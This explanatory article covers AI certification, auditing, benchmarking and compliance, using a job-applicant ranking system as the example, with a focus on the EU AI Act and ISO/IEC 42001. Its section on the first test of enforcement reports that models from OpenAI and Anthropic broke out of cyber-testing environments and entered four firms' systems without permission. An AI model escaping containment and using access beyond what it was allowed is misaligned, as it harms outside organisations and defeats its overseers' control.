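# Certification, Audit, Benchmarking and Compliance Checks for Organisations That Build or Use AI

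## What are certification, audit, benchmarking and compliance checks?

Certification, audit, benchmarking and compliance checks are four ways to check whether an AI system, or the organisation that builds or uses it, meets a stated requirement, and to show others the result. The requirement may come from a law such as the EU AI Act, a voluntary standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, or a contract with a customer. Certification developed around manufactured goods and auditing around company accounts, and practitioners now have to adapt both to software that learns its behaviour from data.

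Bogen observed in *Assessing AI* (2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group in Washington, that practitioners often treat auditing, impact assessment, evaluation and assurance as the same thing. This loose usage has practical effects. In early December 2026 the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic would each hire an external auditor by the end of the month. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Desai had already complained in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the September accord behind the pledges doesn't specify who may do the assessing or what independence means, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells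 such assessments and would profit from stricter rules, but the complaint still seems right, because the term "external auditor" conveys very little on its own.

### An employer buys a ranking system

Suppose an employer receives several thousand job applications a year and buys a machine-learning system that scores each one, so that recruiters can read the highest-scoring first. The supplier, which developed the system and sells it under its own name, is the *provider*. The employer, which uses the system in its own work, is the *deployer*. The applicants have no contract with the supplier and no say in the purchase, though a bad score harms them most.

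The system learns to rank people from past applications rather than from rules written by the supplier. The supplier starts with a large file of these applications and a later outcome for each, such as whether a recruiter invited the person to interview. Software turns each application into numbers and feeds them to a model, a formula with thousands or millions of adjustable values that are initially set more or less at random. The model scores the applicants, and a training program measures how far the scores are from the recorded outcomes, adjusts the values slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this until the scores stop improving. With the final values, the model's scores follow the pattern in the file. If recruiters used to pass over people with gaps in their employment, the model will probably mark gaps down, even though nobody asked for that or wrote it into the code. The supplier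 could hardly write the rules by hand, because even recruiters can't fully explain what makes a good application. Some newer products use a general-purpose language model guided by written instructions, but learned values still determine how the model applies those instructions.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development used this feature to define an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, adopts the same definition. An auditor of a payroll program can read the tax rule in the code and compare it with the statute. The ranking model has no such rule written in its code, so evidence has to come from the scores it produces, the data behind it, or the people who built it and the records they kept.

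### What each check does

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The supplier might run the model on 1,000 applications that experienced recruiters have already sorted, and find that its sorting matches theirs 87% of the time. This score doesn't show whether 87% is good enough, or whether agreement with recruiters was worth measuring.

An *audit* adds a standard of comparison. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from the two bodies that publish most international technical standards, has the fullest set of definitions. It defines an audit as a process of gathering relevant information about something and judging objectively how far it fulfils requirements fixed beforehand. Auditors need to know the requirements first so that they know what information to collect. The 87% can be one piece of evidence in an audit, alongside training records, complaints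 from applicants and interviews with staff. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) uses the same idea to separate audits from impact assessments. The audits it proposes must end in a determination, such as pass or fail, while an impact assessment can end in an open list of risks.

*Certification* comes after that. An independent body reviews the evidence, decides whether it shows that the requirements are met and, if so, issues a written statement, usually for a fixed period. The statement covers only what is within its scope. To keep it valid, the body repeats some of its checks, which ISO/IEC call surveillance, and it can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the requirements are no longer met. ISO/IEC also caution that the statement alone is not a legal guarantee.

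*Compliance* is a duty that certification, audit and benchmarking can help an organisation meet. A compliance check compares what an organisation does with what a law, standard or contract requires. A lawyer may do it with a checklist, or it can draw on benchmarks, audits and certificates together. It is easy to satisfy one of the four without satisfying the others. The employer may comply with employment law without holding a certificate, the supplier may hold a certificate against a standard that no law mentions, and a model can top every benchmark in its field while the employer uses it unlawfully. ISO/IEC uses *conformity assessment* as the umbrella term for demonstrating that stated requirements are met, and deliberately leaves "compliance" undefined.

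Engineers and accountants mean different things by "benchmark", which causes confusion in meetings between them. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the rules that professional accountants follow in this area, defines criteria as "the benchmarks used to measure or evaluate" whatever is under examination. So when an accountant asks for the benchmark, meaning the rule, an engineer will send a test.

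### First, second and third parties

ISO/IEC classify assessments by the interests of the person or organisation that carries them out or controls them. A *first-party* assessment is done by the organisation that supplies the thing being assessed or is itself being assessed. A *second-party* assessment is done by someone with a user's interest in it, typically a buyer. A *third-party* assessment is done by someone who is independent of the supplier and has no user's interest. An internal audit performed by a consultant under the client's direction is still a first-party assessment.

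The same organisation can hold two of these positions at once. The employer makes a second-party assessment of the supplier's product when it tries out the ranking model before paying for it, and a first-party assessment of its own hiring process when it examines how its recruiters use the scores. A first party's formal statement is called a *declaration*, and a third party's is called a *certification*. ISO/IEC have no term for a second party's statement, perhaps because a satisfied buyer can buy the product without issuing one.

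Definitions of "third party" vary. Cen and Alur, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), call an auditor "external" if the audited organisation hires it and "third-party" only if the organisation does not, which puts regulators and journalists in the third-party group. ISO/IEC would count an independent firm as a third party even when the supplier pays its fee, and lists regulators who protect consumers among the second parties. For Kim and colleagues, a third party is anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which, read literally, could include someone else in the same organisation. It is safer to ask who pays the assessor and who can overrule it than to rely on the label.

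In *accreditation*, an accreditation body examines a certifier or testing laboratory and formally recognises that it is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. The body does not normally examine the ranking model itself. Its authority may come from a government, from contracts, or just from the market's acceptance. Little accreditation exists for AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for building an accreditation system, on the grounds that safety claims about AI still rest on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies chose.

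### Model, system and organisation

A certificate or audit report applies to a specific object. ISO/IEC allow this object to be almost anything, including a product, process, set of data, claim, person or organisation. With AI, readers most often mix up the model, the system built around it, and the organisation that runs it.

The model is the trained list of numbers. The system is the model plus everything else used to turn an application into a decision, including the program that extracts text from a CV, any filters or written instructions, the cut-off score and the recruiter's screen. The program that extracts text may garble two-column CVs. The employer may interview only the top 5%, where small differences in score between groups of applicants turn into large differences in who gets an interview. A test of the model alone would miss both problems. An assessment of the organisation covers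 its policies, roles, records and reviews, which can all be in good order at a supplier whose model ranks people badly.

Kim and colleagues draw on earlier work that distinguishes process audits, which examine an organisation's governance and quality management, from technology-oriented audits, which examine what a system can do and how it behaves. Researchers have developed the two largely separately, and Kim and colleagues propose an assurance method that combines them. They acknowledge that the method does not establish that good process causes good outcomes. They rely on that claim as a widely accepted premise and say that proving it would take long-term studies across many fields. Anyone who treats a certificate about an organisation as evidence about a particular model relies on the same premise, usually without stating it.

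The parties and the objects together give the range of checks open to each player in the hiring example.

| Who | What they could do | What they examine | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Benchmark the model on applications kept out of training | Model | A score |
| Supplier | Internal audit of how its staff build and test products | Organisation | Findings for management |
| Supplier | Declare that the product meets a standard or law | System | A first-party declaration |
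| Employer | Trial on its own past applications before purchase | System | A decision to buy or refuse |
| Employer | Audit of the supplier, if the contract allows it | Organisation | Demands for changes |
| Employer | Compliance check of its own use of the scores | System in use | A list of gaps to close |
| Independent audit firm | External audit against a law or standard | System or organisation | A formal conclusion |
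| Certification body | Certification of the supplier's management system | Organisation | A certificate with a scope and an end date |
| Accreditation body | Assessment of the certification body | The certifier | Accreditation |
| Regulator | Inspection or investigation | Any of these | An order, a fine or no action |
| Researchers and journalists | Made-up applications sent in from outside | System in use | Published findings |

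No row gives a full view. The supplier knows the training data but often never learns who got the job. The employer has that information but can't see inside the model. An outside auditor could in principle combine what both companies know, if they cooperate.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Financial auditors have an established way of stating how much confidence to place in a conclusion, and many proposals for auditing AI use it too. The main text is IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the standard for assurance on matters other than historical financial statements, including whether an organisation has complied with a law. Every such engagement involves at least a responsible party (here, the employer), a practitioner who examines the matter, and intended users who rely on the result, such as a regulator. The practitioner tries to control the risk of giving a clean conclusion when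 the information is wrong in a way that matters to users.

In a *reasonable assurance* engagement, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce that risk to an acceptably low level, though not to zero, and gives a positive opinion. IAASB's model wording is "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects, with XYZ law." In a *limited assurance* engagement, the practitioner does less work, accepts a greater risk and words the conclusion negatively. For the employer, it would say that, based on the work done, "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that" the employer broke the law in any material respect. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, explains that limited assurance usually involves fewer or different tests, or smaller samples. The threshold for a material error is the same in both types of engagement.

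To give reasonable assurance about the ranking system, an auditor might re-score a large sample of last year's applications, trace the scores through to actual interviews, and test who can change the cut-off. To give limited assurance, the same auditor might interview the head of recruitment, read the supplier's test report, and recalculate a few figures. Both audits could find nothing wrong, and a hurried reader could easily assume that their conclusions offer the same level of assurance.

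Limited assurance also covers a very wide range. IAASB places the bottom just above the point where users' confidence rises by a "clearly more than inconsequential" amount, and the top just below reasonable assurance. A limited assurance report normally describes the work in more detail than a reasonable assurance report does, because readers couldn't otherwise tell where in the range it falls. ICAEW warn that questions to management reveal less about a carbon footprint that one employee calculated on a spreadsheet than about a company's half-year accounts. A light review of the accounts can be useful because the auditor already knows the business and can rely on double-entry bookkeeping, which forces figures to agree with one another. The spreadsheet offers no such support, and in most firms the records behind a hiring model are probably closer to the spreadsheet than to the accounts.

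Two further rules in the accountants' system have no firm counterpart in AI. A practitioner who can't get enough evidence for reasonable assurance may not switch to limited assurance partway through for that reason. And if a client hires someone only to run agreed procedures and report the results, the IAASB does not regard the work as assurance, and under its framework, practitioners should avoid words like "audit" in the report where they could mislead. Accountants treat an audit of financial statements as one kind of assurance engagement. In AI, Lam and colleagues describe "audit" as covering everything from journalists probing a product from outside to a developer's own tests before release. Kim and colleagues reserve "assurance" for constructive work throughout a system's life, with "audit" as the retrospective and more punitive part of it.

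### Five yardsticks of rigour

Since the names are unreliable, it is more useful to compare checks on five properties: how independent the assessor is, how precise the criteria are, how much access the assessor has, how strong the evidence is, and what happens if the check is failed. A check can do well on one and badly on another. A journalist who sends made-up applications to the employer is highly independent but has almost no access, while the supplier's own engineers have extensive access but little independence.

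On *independence*, Bogen asks who controls which systems are examined, what the assessor may ask, and whether the findings are published. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets more concrete conditions for evaluators who work inside AI companies. They should not belong to or answer to an AI company or do other significant business with one, their pay should not depend on what they find, and they should keep full editorial control. Lam and colleagues accept that the audited company may pay for the audit, as in finance, if there are strict safeguards against conflicts of interest. ISO/IEC distinguish independence, meaning freedom from someone else's control, from impartiality, meaning objectivity about the result. For example, an audit firm that hopes for next year's contract may be independent but not impartial.

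*Precise criteria* are ones that two competent auditors would apply in the same way. Lam and colleagues want conditions that let an auditor reach an unambiguous view from evidence that can be obtained. "The ranking system shall be fair" does not meet this standard, but "The employer shall compare the interview rates of men and women every year and publish the result" does. However, a precise rule can miss other problems. This one would not help an applicant whose CV the CV reader garbled. Bogen says narrow criteria are good at forcing action on known problems, but warns policymakers against pursuing them at the expense of broader inquiry, which is how assessors discover harms that nobody had listed.

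On *depth of access*, Cen and Alur argue that auditors should have at least black-box access, meaning that they can choose inputs and see the outputs. For the ranking system, an auditor could submit pairs of applications that are identical except for the name. Any consistent difference in score comes from the system itself, and the supplier need not reveal trade secrets. Such a test can't show whether the supplier knew about the difference or followed good practice in development. For that the auditor needs documents, training data or interviews. Cen and Alur would grant more access case by case, depending on what the audit has to prove, and doubt that auditors often need access to the whole development process.

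Accountants divide the *strength of evidence* into sufficiency, which is quantity, and appropriateness, which is quality. Both depend partly on who produced the evidence. Lam and colleagues distinguish direct assessment, in which the auditor tests the system, from indirect verification, in which the company tests it and the auditor checks the company's work. They grant that direct assessment guards better against rubber-stamping, but they base their own method on verification, partly because it is cheaper at scale and partly because auditors who run the tests themselves may lack the distance to judge them. A second auditor could review those tests, though, which weakens the second reason. Quality also depends on whether a test measures what people take it to measure, known as *construct validity*. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*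 (2026) describes this as notoriously hard to achieve for AI. For example, the supplier's 87% measures how well the model imitates recruiters, but an employer could easily read it as a measure of how well the model finds good staff. Limited and reasonable assurance are labels for different strengths of evidence, as are the AI Assurance Levels proposed for audits of large AI developers.

The *consequences of failure* range from nothing to the loss of a market. A bad result in the employer's internal audit may lead to only a memo. The same result could lead a certifier to withdraw a certificate, the employer to cancel the contract, or a regulator to order the employer to stop using the system. Heavier consequences give a supplier more reason both to fix its product and to pressure whoever writes the report. Desai gives the example of a developer that disputes a serious security finding or tries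 to narrow the scope so that the finding is left out. An assessor that depends on that developer for its next contract would find it hard to resist.

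## What does the EU AI Act oblige organisations to check and prove?

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, makes many of these checks legal duties. Before selling the ranking system in the EU, the supplier will have to examine it, document it, and declare in writing that it meets the Act's requirements. The employer will have fewer duties, which begin when it uses the system. Neither will have to bring in an outside assessor. These duties start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than first planned.

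The Act applies to providers and deployers outside the EU if their system's output is used in the EU, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's (2026) copy of the text, which marks this year's changes.

### Is the system high-risk?

The full procedure applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, whether through product safety law or a list of sensitive uses.

Product safety law matters when it requires third-party assessment of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, and AI is either a safety component of that product or the product itself. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the definition of "safety component". Software that only makes a lift more energy-efficient now falls outside the definition, unless a malfunction would endanger someone.

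Annex III lists the sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The employment entry includes systems meant to analyse and filter job applications or evaluate candidates, so the ranking system is high-risk.

Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. A tool that converts CVs into a common format might qualify. The ranking system can't, because the exemption never applies to systems that profile people, and scoring applicants on their personal characteristics is profiling. A supplier that claims the exemption has to write down its reasoning, which national authorities can ask to see, and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus shortened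 the registration but still requires it.

The provider makes this first decision itself, so it has an obvious incentive to understate what its product does. The Commission's draft guidelines on classification make that harder. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, classification under the guidelines depends on the intended purpose, whether or not anyone has used the system yet. The guidelines also treat several AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. A supplier therefore couldn't sell an AI-based CV reader and a scoring model as two harmless tools if together they determine who gets an interview.

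### The supplier's work before sale

*Risk management* comes first. Article 9 requires the supplier to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and in foreseeable misuse, and to reduce them until it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It must keep doing this for as long as the system is in use. For the ranking system, one risk is that the model marks down career gaps, which would hurt women more often than men. A foreseeable misuse is recruiters reading only the first page of results. The supplier has to test the system against measures and thresholds it sets in advance, such as a maximum difference between men's and women's interview rates. The Act doesn't set that maximum, so two suppliers could follow Article 9 carefully and allow very different gaps in interview rates.

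*Data governance*, under Article 10, covers the file of past applications. This data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Applications to a bank in Frankfurt, for example, may not be representative of nurses applying to a hospital in Porto. The supplier must also look for biases in the data and take steps against them.

Checking for ethnic bias usually requires data on ethnicity, which EU privacy law lets organisations process only in narrow circumstances. A new Article 4a allows the supplier to use such data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic data, won't work. The supplier must restrict access to the data, share it with nobody else, and delete it after correcting the bias. The Omnibus extended this permission to deployers, so the employer may now run the same kind of check on its own results, although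 Article 4a doesn't oblige it to.

*Technical documentation* records all of this for an authority or assessor to read. Annex IV requires it to cover the system's design, its training data, its test results and the plan for monitoring it after release. The supplier must keep the file for ten years. Small and mid-sized firms may fill in a simplified form, which assessors must accept.

The system must keep automatic logs, allow people to oversee it, and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The supplier must state the system's accuracy figures in the instructions for use, which could include the 87% agreement with recruiters.

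Article 17 also requires the supplier to have a *quality management system*, meaning written policies and procedures that cover thirteen matters, including design control, testing, data handling, incident reporting and who is accountable for what. The supplier therefore has to produce evidence about its own organisation as well as the system it sells.

### Who does the assessing

Once the file is ready, someone has to compare it with the requirements. Article 43 determines who does that.

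The supplier of the ranking system follows the internal control procedure in Annex VI. It verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines its technical documentation to see whether the product meets the requirements, and checks that its development process and monitoring plan match that documentation. It doesn't have to send the result to anyone for approval. In the previous section's terms, this is a first-party assessment that ends in a declaration.

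Under Annex VII, the provider submits its quality management system and technical documentation to a *notified body*, an independent organisation that an EU member state has designated for such assessments. The provider also declares that it hasn't applied to another notified body, which discourages shopping around for a favourable assessment. The body can access the training and test data, and can run its own tests if the provider's don't convince it. As a last resort, it can ask for the trained model, including its parameters. For a system on the Annex III list, the resulting certificate lasts at most four years, and the body audits the provider periodically during that time.

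| Kind of system | Procedure | Is a notified body involved? |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, including recruitment, education, credit and policing | Internal control (Annex VI) | No |
| Biometrics, where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | Provider chooses Annex VI or Annex VII | Only if the provider chooses it |
| Biometrics, where those standards are missing or the provider has applied only part of them | Annex VII | Yes, or a public authority in its place for police and migration uses |
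| AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | The procedure in the law for that product, with the Act's requirements added | Depends on the product law |
| AI in machinery | Separate rules under the Machinery Regulation | Depends on that Regulation |

Most high-risk uses listed in Annex III need no outside assessor. The European Union confirmed in the Omnibus that, within Annex III, notified bodies currently deal only with biometrics.

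For products that contain AI, the Omnibus text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, requires the provider to follow the assessment procedure in the product's own law. That assessment must also cover the AI Act's requirements and the quality management system the Act requires. If the product law lets a manufacturer rely on harmonised standards instead of using a notified body, the manufacturer keeps that choice after adding AI.

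Under certain conditions, notified bodies that already work under product law may also assess high-risk AI for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the product duties begin, so these bodies will need a designation under the AI Act to continue assessing high-risk AI.

### Is self-assessment good enough?

In recital 125 of the original Act, the legislators explained that they limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers knew product safety, while systems such as hiring software posed different kinds of risk. A shortage of competent assessors is a serious problem, because a certificate from a body that doesn't understand the system could mislead people more than no certificate would. The legislators postponed the high-risk rules in 2026 partly because member states had been slow to set up their conformity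 assessment frameworks, which supports the worry about capacity.

Internal control also has practical advantages. The supplier has the training data and the engineers, and doesn't have to wait for an assessor. The supplier remains legally responsible for what it declares. EU law has long let manufacturers of many ordinary products assess themselves on the same basis, with authorities checking afterwards.

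But that approach works best where faults are visible and the rules are precise. A parent can see that a toy has broken, and a standard can specify how small a loose part may be. But a rejected job applicant can't tell whether the AI system lowered her score because of a career gap, so she is unlikely to complain, and without complaints an authority has little reason to examine that supplier's file.

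Article 43 is also harder to defend because it is stricter about biometrics than about hiring. A biometric provider may assess itself only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications. If there are none, it must go to a notified body. The supplier of a system that ranks job applicants may assess itself whether or not any standard exists. It can decide what "acceptable" risk and "appropriate" accuracy mean, then judge its product against that interpretation. By the previous section's measures, this self-assessment has excellent access to evidence, little independence and imprecise criteria.

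Requiring outside assessment for every listed use would probably have produced long queues and some poor certificates, so relying on internal control for most of them was a reasonable starting point. That choice will be much harder to justify if the standards are still missing in December 2027. Article 43(6) lets the Commission extend the outside assessment in Annex VII to the other listed uses without a new law, after it considers how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Inspections will be needed to show how well internal control has worked, because suppliers are unlikely to record their failures in their own files.

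### From declaration to monitoring

If the assessment is favourable, the supplier signs an *EU declaration of conformity* and so takes responsibility for compliance. It then applies the *CE marking* also found on toys and kettles. For software, the marking can be digital. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its number appears next to the mark. The ranking system's mark will have no number, so a buyer should read it as the supplier's own claim.

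The supplier also registers itself and the system in an EU database, most of which the public can search. Systems for policing and migration go into a restricted section, and those for critical infrastructure go into national registers.

Article 72 requires the supplier to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life after release. The supplier depends on employers for much of this data, because they know whom they interviewed and hired. If the supplier finds that the system doesn't comply, it must correct, withdraw or disable it. It must also report serious incidents to the national authority, usually within 15 days of learning of them. Serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by the ranking system could count even if nobody was physically hurt. If the system is substantially modified, the supplier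 must repeat the conformity assessment.

National market surveillance authorities can demand the documentation and, under stricter conditions, the source code. Providers and deployers that breach their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reported that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, but they can't yet enforce the high-risk duties.

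### What the employer must do

Article 26 assumes that a good system can do harm in careless hands. The employer must follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. A junior recruiter who can't move an applicant up the list would not qualify. The employer must also:

- make sure that the data it feeds in is relevant and sufficiently representative, so far as it controls that data;
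- monitor the system, and tell the supplier and the authority and stop using it if it appears to present a risk;
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
- tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them;
- tell workers and their representatives before using such a system on existing staff, for instance to rank candidates for promotion.

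Under Article 86, a rejected applicant who is significantly affected by the decision can ask the employer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This could be difficult for an employer that knows only the score. It will have to get a clear explanation from the supplier, preferably through the contract.

Article 26 does not expressly oblige the employer to compare interview rates between groups. The employer must monitor the system on the basis of the supplier's instructions for use, so the quality of that monitoring depends heavily on those instructions. Anti-discrimination law still applies, and a prudent employer would compare the rates anyway.

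Article 27 also requires some deployers to carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment*. Public bodies and private firms that provide public services must do one before using most Annex III systems. So must any organisation that uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A public hospital that buys the ranking system would describe how it will use the scores, who might be harmed and how, who will oversee the system, and what it will do if things go wrong. It would then notify the national authority of the result. A private retailer using the same system would not have to do this, although its applicants face much the same risks. The Omnibus lets deployers reuse parts of the impact assessment they already carry out under data protection law.

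An employer can also become a provider without intending to. If its recruiters set up a general office chatbot to rank applicants, they have given it a high-risk purpose, and Article 25 transfers the provider's duties to the employer. The original supplier must then hand over documentation, explain known failures, and give access for testing, unless it clearly stated that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Many suppliers will probably include that statement in their terms, so the employer will have to meet all the provider's duties with little of the information it needs to do so.

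### Standards and the presumption of conformity

*Harmonised standards* are supposed to translate the Act's terms, such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently representative", into requirements an engineer can test. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write them at the Commission's request. If the Commission finds that a standard reflects the law, it cites the standard in the Official Journal of the European Union.

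Citation creates a *presumption of conformity*. The European Commission explains that this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which have to show that a system doesn't comply. A provider may prove compliance without following the standards, but it then has to make the whole argument itself. The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers, and an authority can still rebut it with evidence.

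The first standard is EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 brought it into effect through the Official Journal on 14 October. The law firm CMS described the October 2025 draft as turning Article 17 into controls that organisations can implement and auditors can check, covering governance, documentation and evidence over a system's whole life. An annex maps its clauses to the Act. The Commission asked for a new standard because it found that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001, the existing international standard for AI management systems, didn't match what the Act requires.

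A supplier that follows EN 18286 can show that it has a sound procedure for testing its model. The standard isn't meant to settle how accurate the model should be or how large a gap between men and women is tolerable. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, CEN-CENELEC's own announcement, says "This standard changes everything", but that overstates its effect on the ranking system.

Even the standard's legal effect is slightly uncertain. CMS expected providers that comply with it to gain a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers. But in its request to the standards bodies, the European Commission described the presumption as applying to Articles 9 to 15, and quality management is in Article 17. This may matter little in practice, since an authority would struggle to fault a provider for following a standard that the Commission requested and cited.

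The request covered ten areas. The standards still missing are those on:

- risk management;
- the governance and quality of datasets;
- logging;
- information for users;
- human oversight;
- accuracy;
- robustness;
- cybersecurity;
- conformity assessment itself.

These include nearly everything the supplier would need to judge whether its product, rather than its paperwork, is good enough. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, confirms that the rest were still in development that month.

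Some people also object to how the standards are written. The standards have legal effect, yet technical committees draft them, and Commission officials attend the meetings but do not take part in the drafting. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman called for more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman had closed the underlying inquiry two days earlier without finding maladministration, according to the register entry for a reply from the European Commission (2026).

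### Why the high-risk rules are late

The Omnibus, dated 8 July 2026, postponed the duties for Annex III systems, including the ranking system, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It postponed those for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

The European Union's reasons were that standards and guidance had arrived late and that countries had been slow to appoint national authorities, which would have made compliance much more expensive than expected. The standards were indeed late. According to the European Parliament, the Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which it later moved to August 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both dates.

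The legislators also said that the changes would not reduce the level of protection. That is doubtful for people who apply for jobs before December 2027. Privacy and anti-discrimination law still protect them, but until then the Act does not require suppliers to produce the evidence that would help applicants use those laws. The new dates are fixed, so if the standards were delayed again, suppliers would again have to prepare without them.

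A transitional rule gives suppliers a reason to release products early. If a supplier has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model without a conformity assessment until it significantly changes the design. The rule suits an X-ray machine, whose design stays the same for years, but hiring software changes far more often. Suppliers and authorities may well disagree about which of its updates are significant.

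### General-purpose models

The Act regulates general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, separately because they have no single intended purpose. Their providers must keep technical documentation, give companies that build on the models the information they need, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. The models do not need CE marking or a conformity assessment.

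The heavier duties apply to models with *systemic risk*, meaning that their capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, and the Commission can also designate others. Under Article 55, the provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure against attack. Article 55 doesn't say who should evaluate the model.

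The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the Commission endorsed in 2025, goes further. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to have both their own staff and qualified, independent external evaluators test their models. The external evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk and adequate information security, and the company has to give them enough access, information and time.

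A company can skip external evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second is when it searched early for evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception accounts for the shortage of qualified evaluators, but a company could also end up relying on it because it offered unattractive terms.

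The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the Code's commitment to assign four roles within the company: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance about it. The company must give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power.

A signatory can use the Code to show how it complies, but it gets no presumption of conformity. Only harmonised standards provide one, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

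The provisions on models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported. The Commission, through its AI Office, can now demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. It can order a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

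The Omnibus also put the AI Office in charge of supervising most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If OpenAI sold its own applicant-ranking product, the AI Office would generally supervise OpenAI, while a national authority would supervise an unrelated employer that used the product. Where such a system needs third-party assessment before sale, the Commission, which houses the AI Office, is responsible for that assessment, so it would both assess the product and enforce the rules on it.

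### The first test of enforcement

The Commission may soon use these powers against OpenAI and Anthropic. In summer 2026 both companies disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. This happened while the companies were testing the models' ability to attack and defend computer networks, according to *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026), from the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai. In October the AI Office asked both companies for more information.

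Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic by 6 December. Formal proceedings could open within the month. The agents had hacked four firms, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers.

The companies were doing roughly what Article 55 requires when this happened. Testing whether a model can break into networks is a standard way to evaluate a systemic risk, and it means giving a capable model tools and a reason to attack. A case would therefore probably depend on how well the companies contained their tests, and the Act gives little detail on containment.

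*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers doubt the Act applies at all, because it exempts research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development carried out before a model goes on the market, so the answer could depend on when each model was released. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The companies could argue that they never meant to test in the real world, and the Commission could respond that the testing took place in real-world conditions because four firms were hacked.

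## What does an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate show?

The supplier of the ranking system can sell it in the EU based on its own declaration, but a careful customer may still want an outsider's opinion. The supplier can offer an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which shows that an independent body sampled how the company manages its AI work and found that it met an international standard. The certificate doesn't show that the ranking system is accurate or fair, because the certifier doesn't have to test the system.

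### What the standard requires

ISO's *Information technology* (2023), the full text of ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for an AI *management system*, meaning the policies, roles, records and reviews an organisation uses to control its AI work. The standard applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI, so the supplier and the employer could each get a certificate. Its clauses are numbered like those in ISO's standards for quality and information security, so a company that already meets one of those can extend its existing procedures. *What Are the ISO 42001 Requirements?* (Sajewski, 2024) lists the subjects of the seven main clauses as context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement.

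The company first sets the *scope* by working out what its AI systems are for, who has an interest in them, and which of those people's requirements the management system will address. The scope can cover only part of a company. The supplier could certify the team behind its interview-scheduling tool but not the team behind the ranking system, and a customer who saw only a mention of certification on the website wouldn't know.

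Top management then adopts an *AI policy*, which must include commitments to meet applicable requirements and to keep improving the management system.

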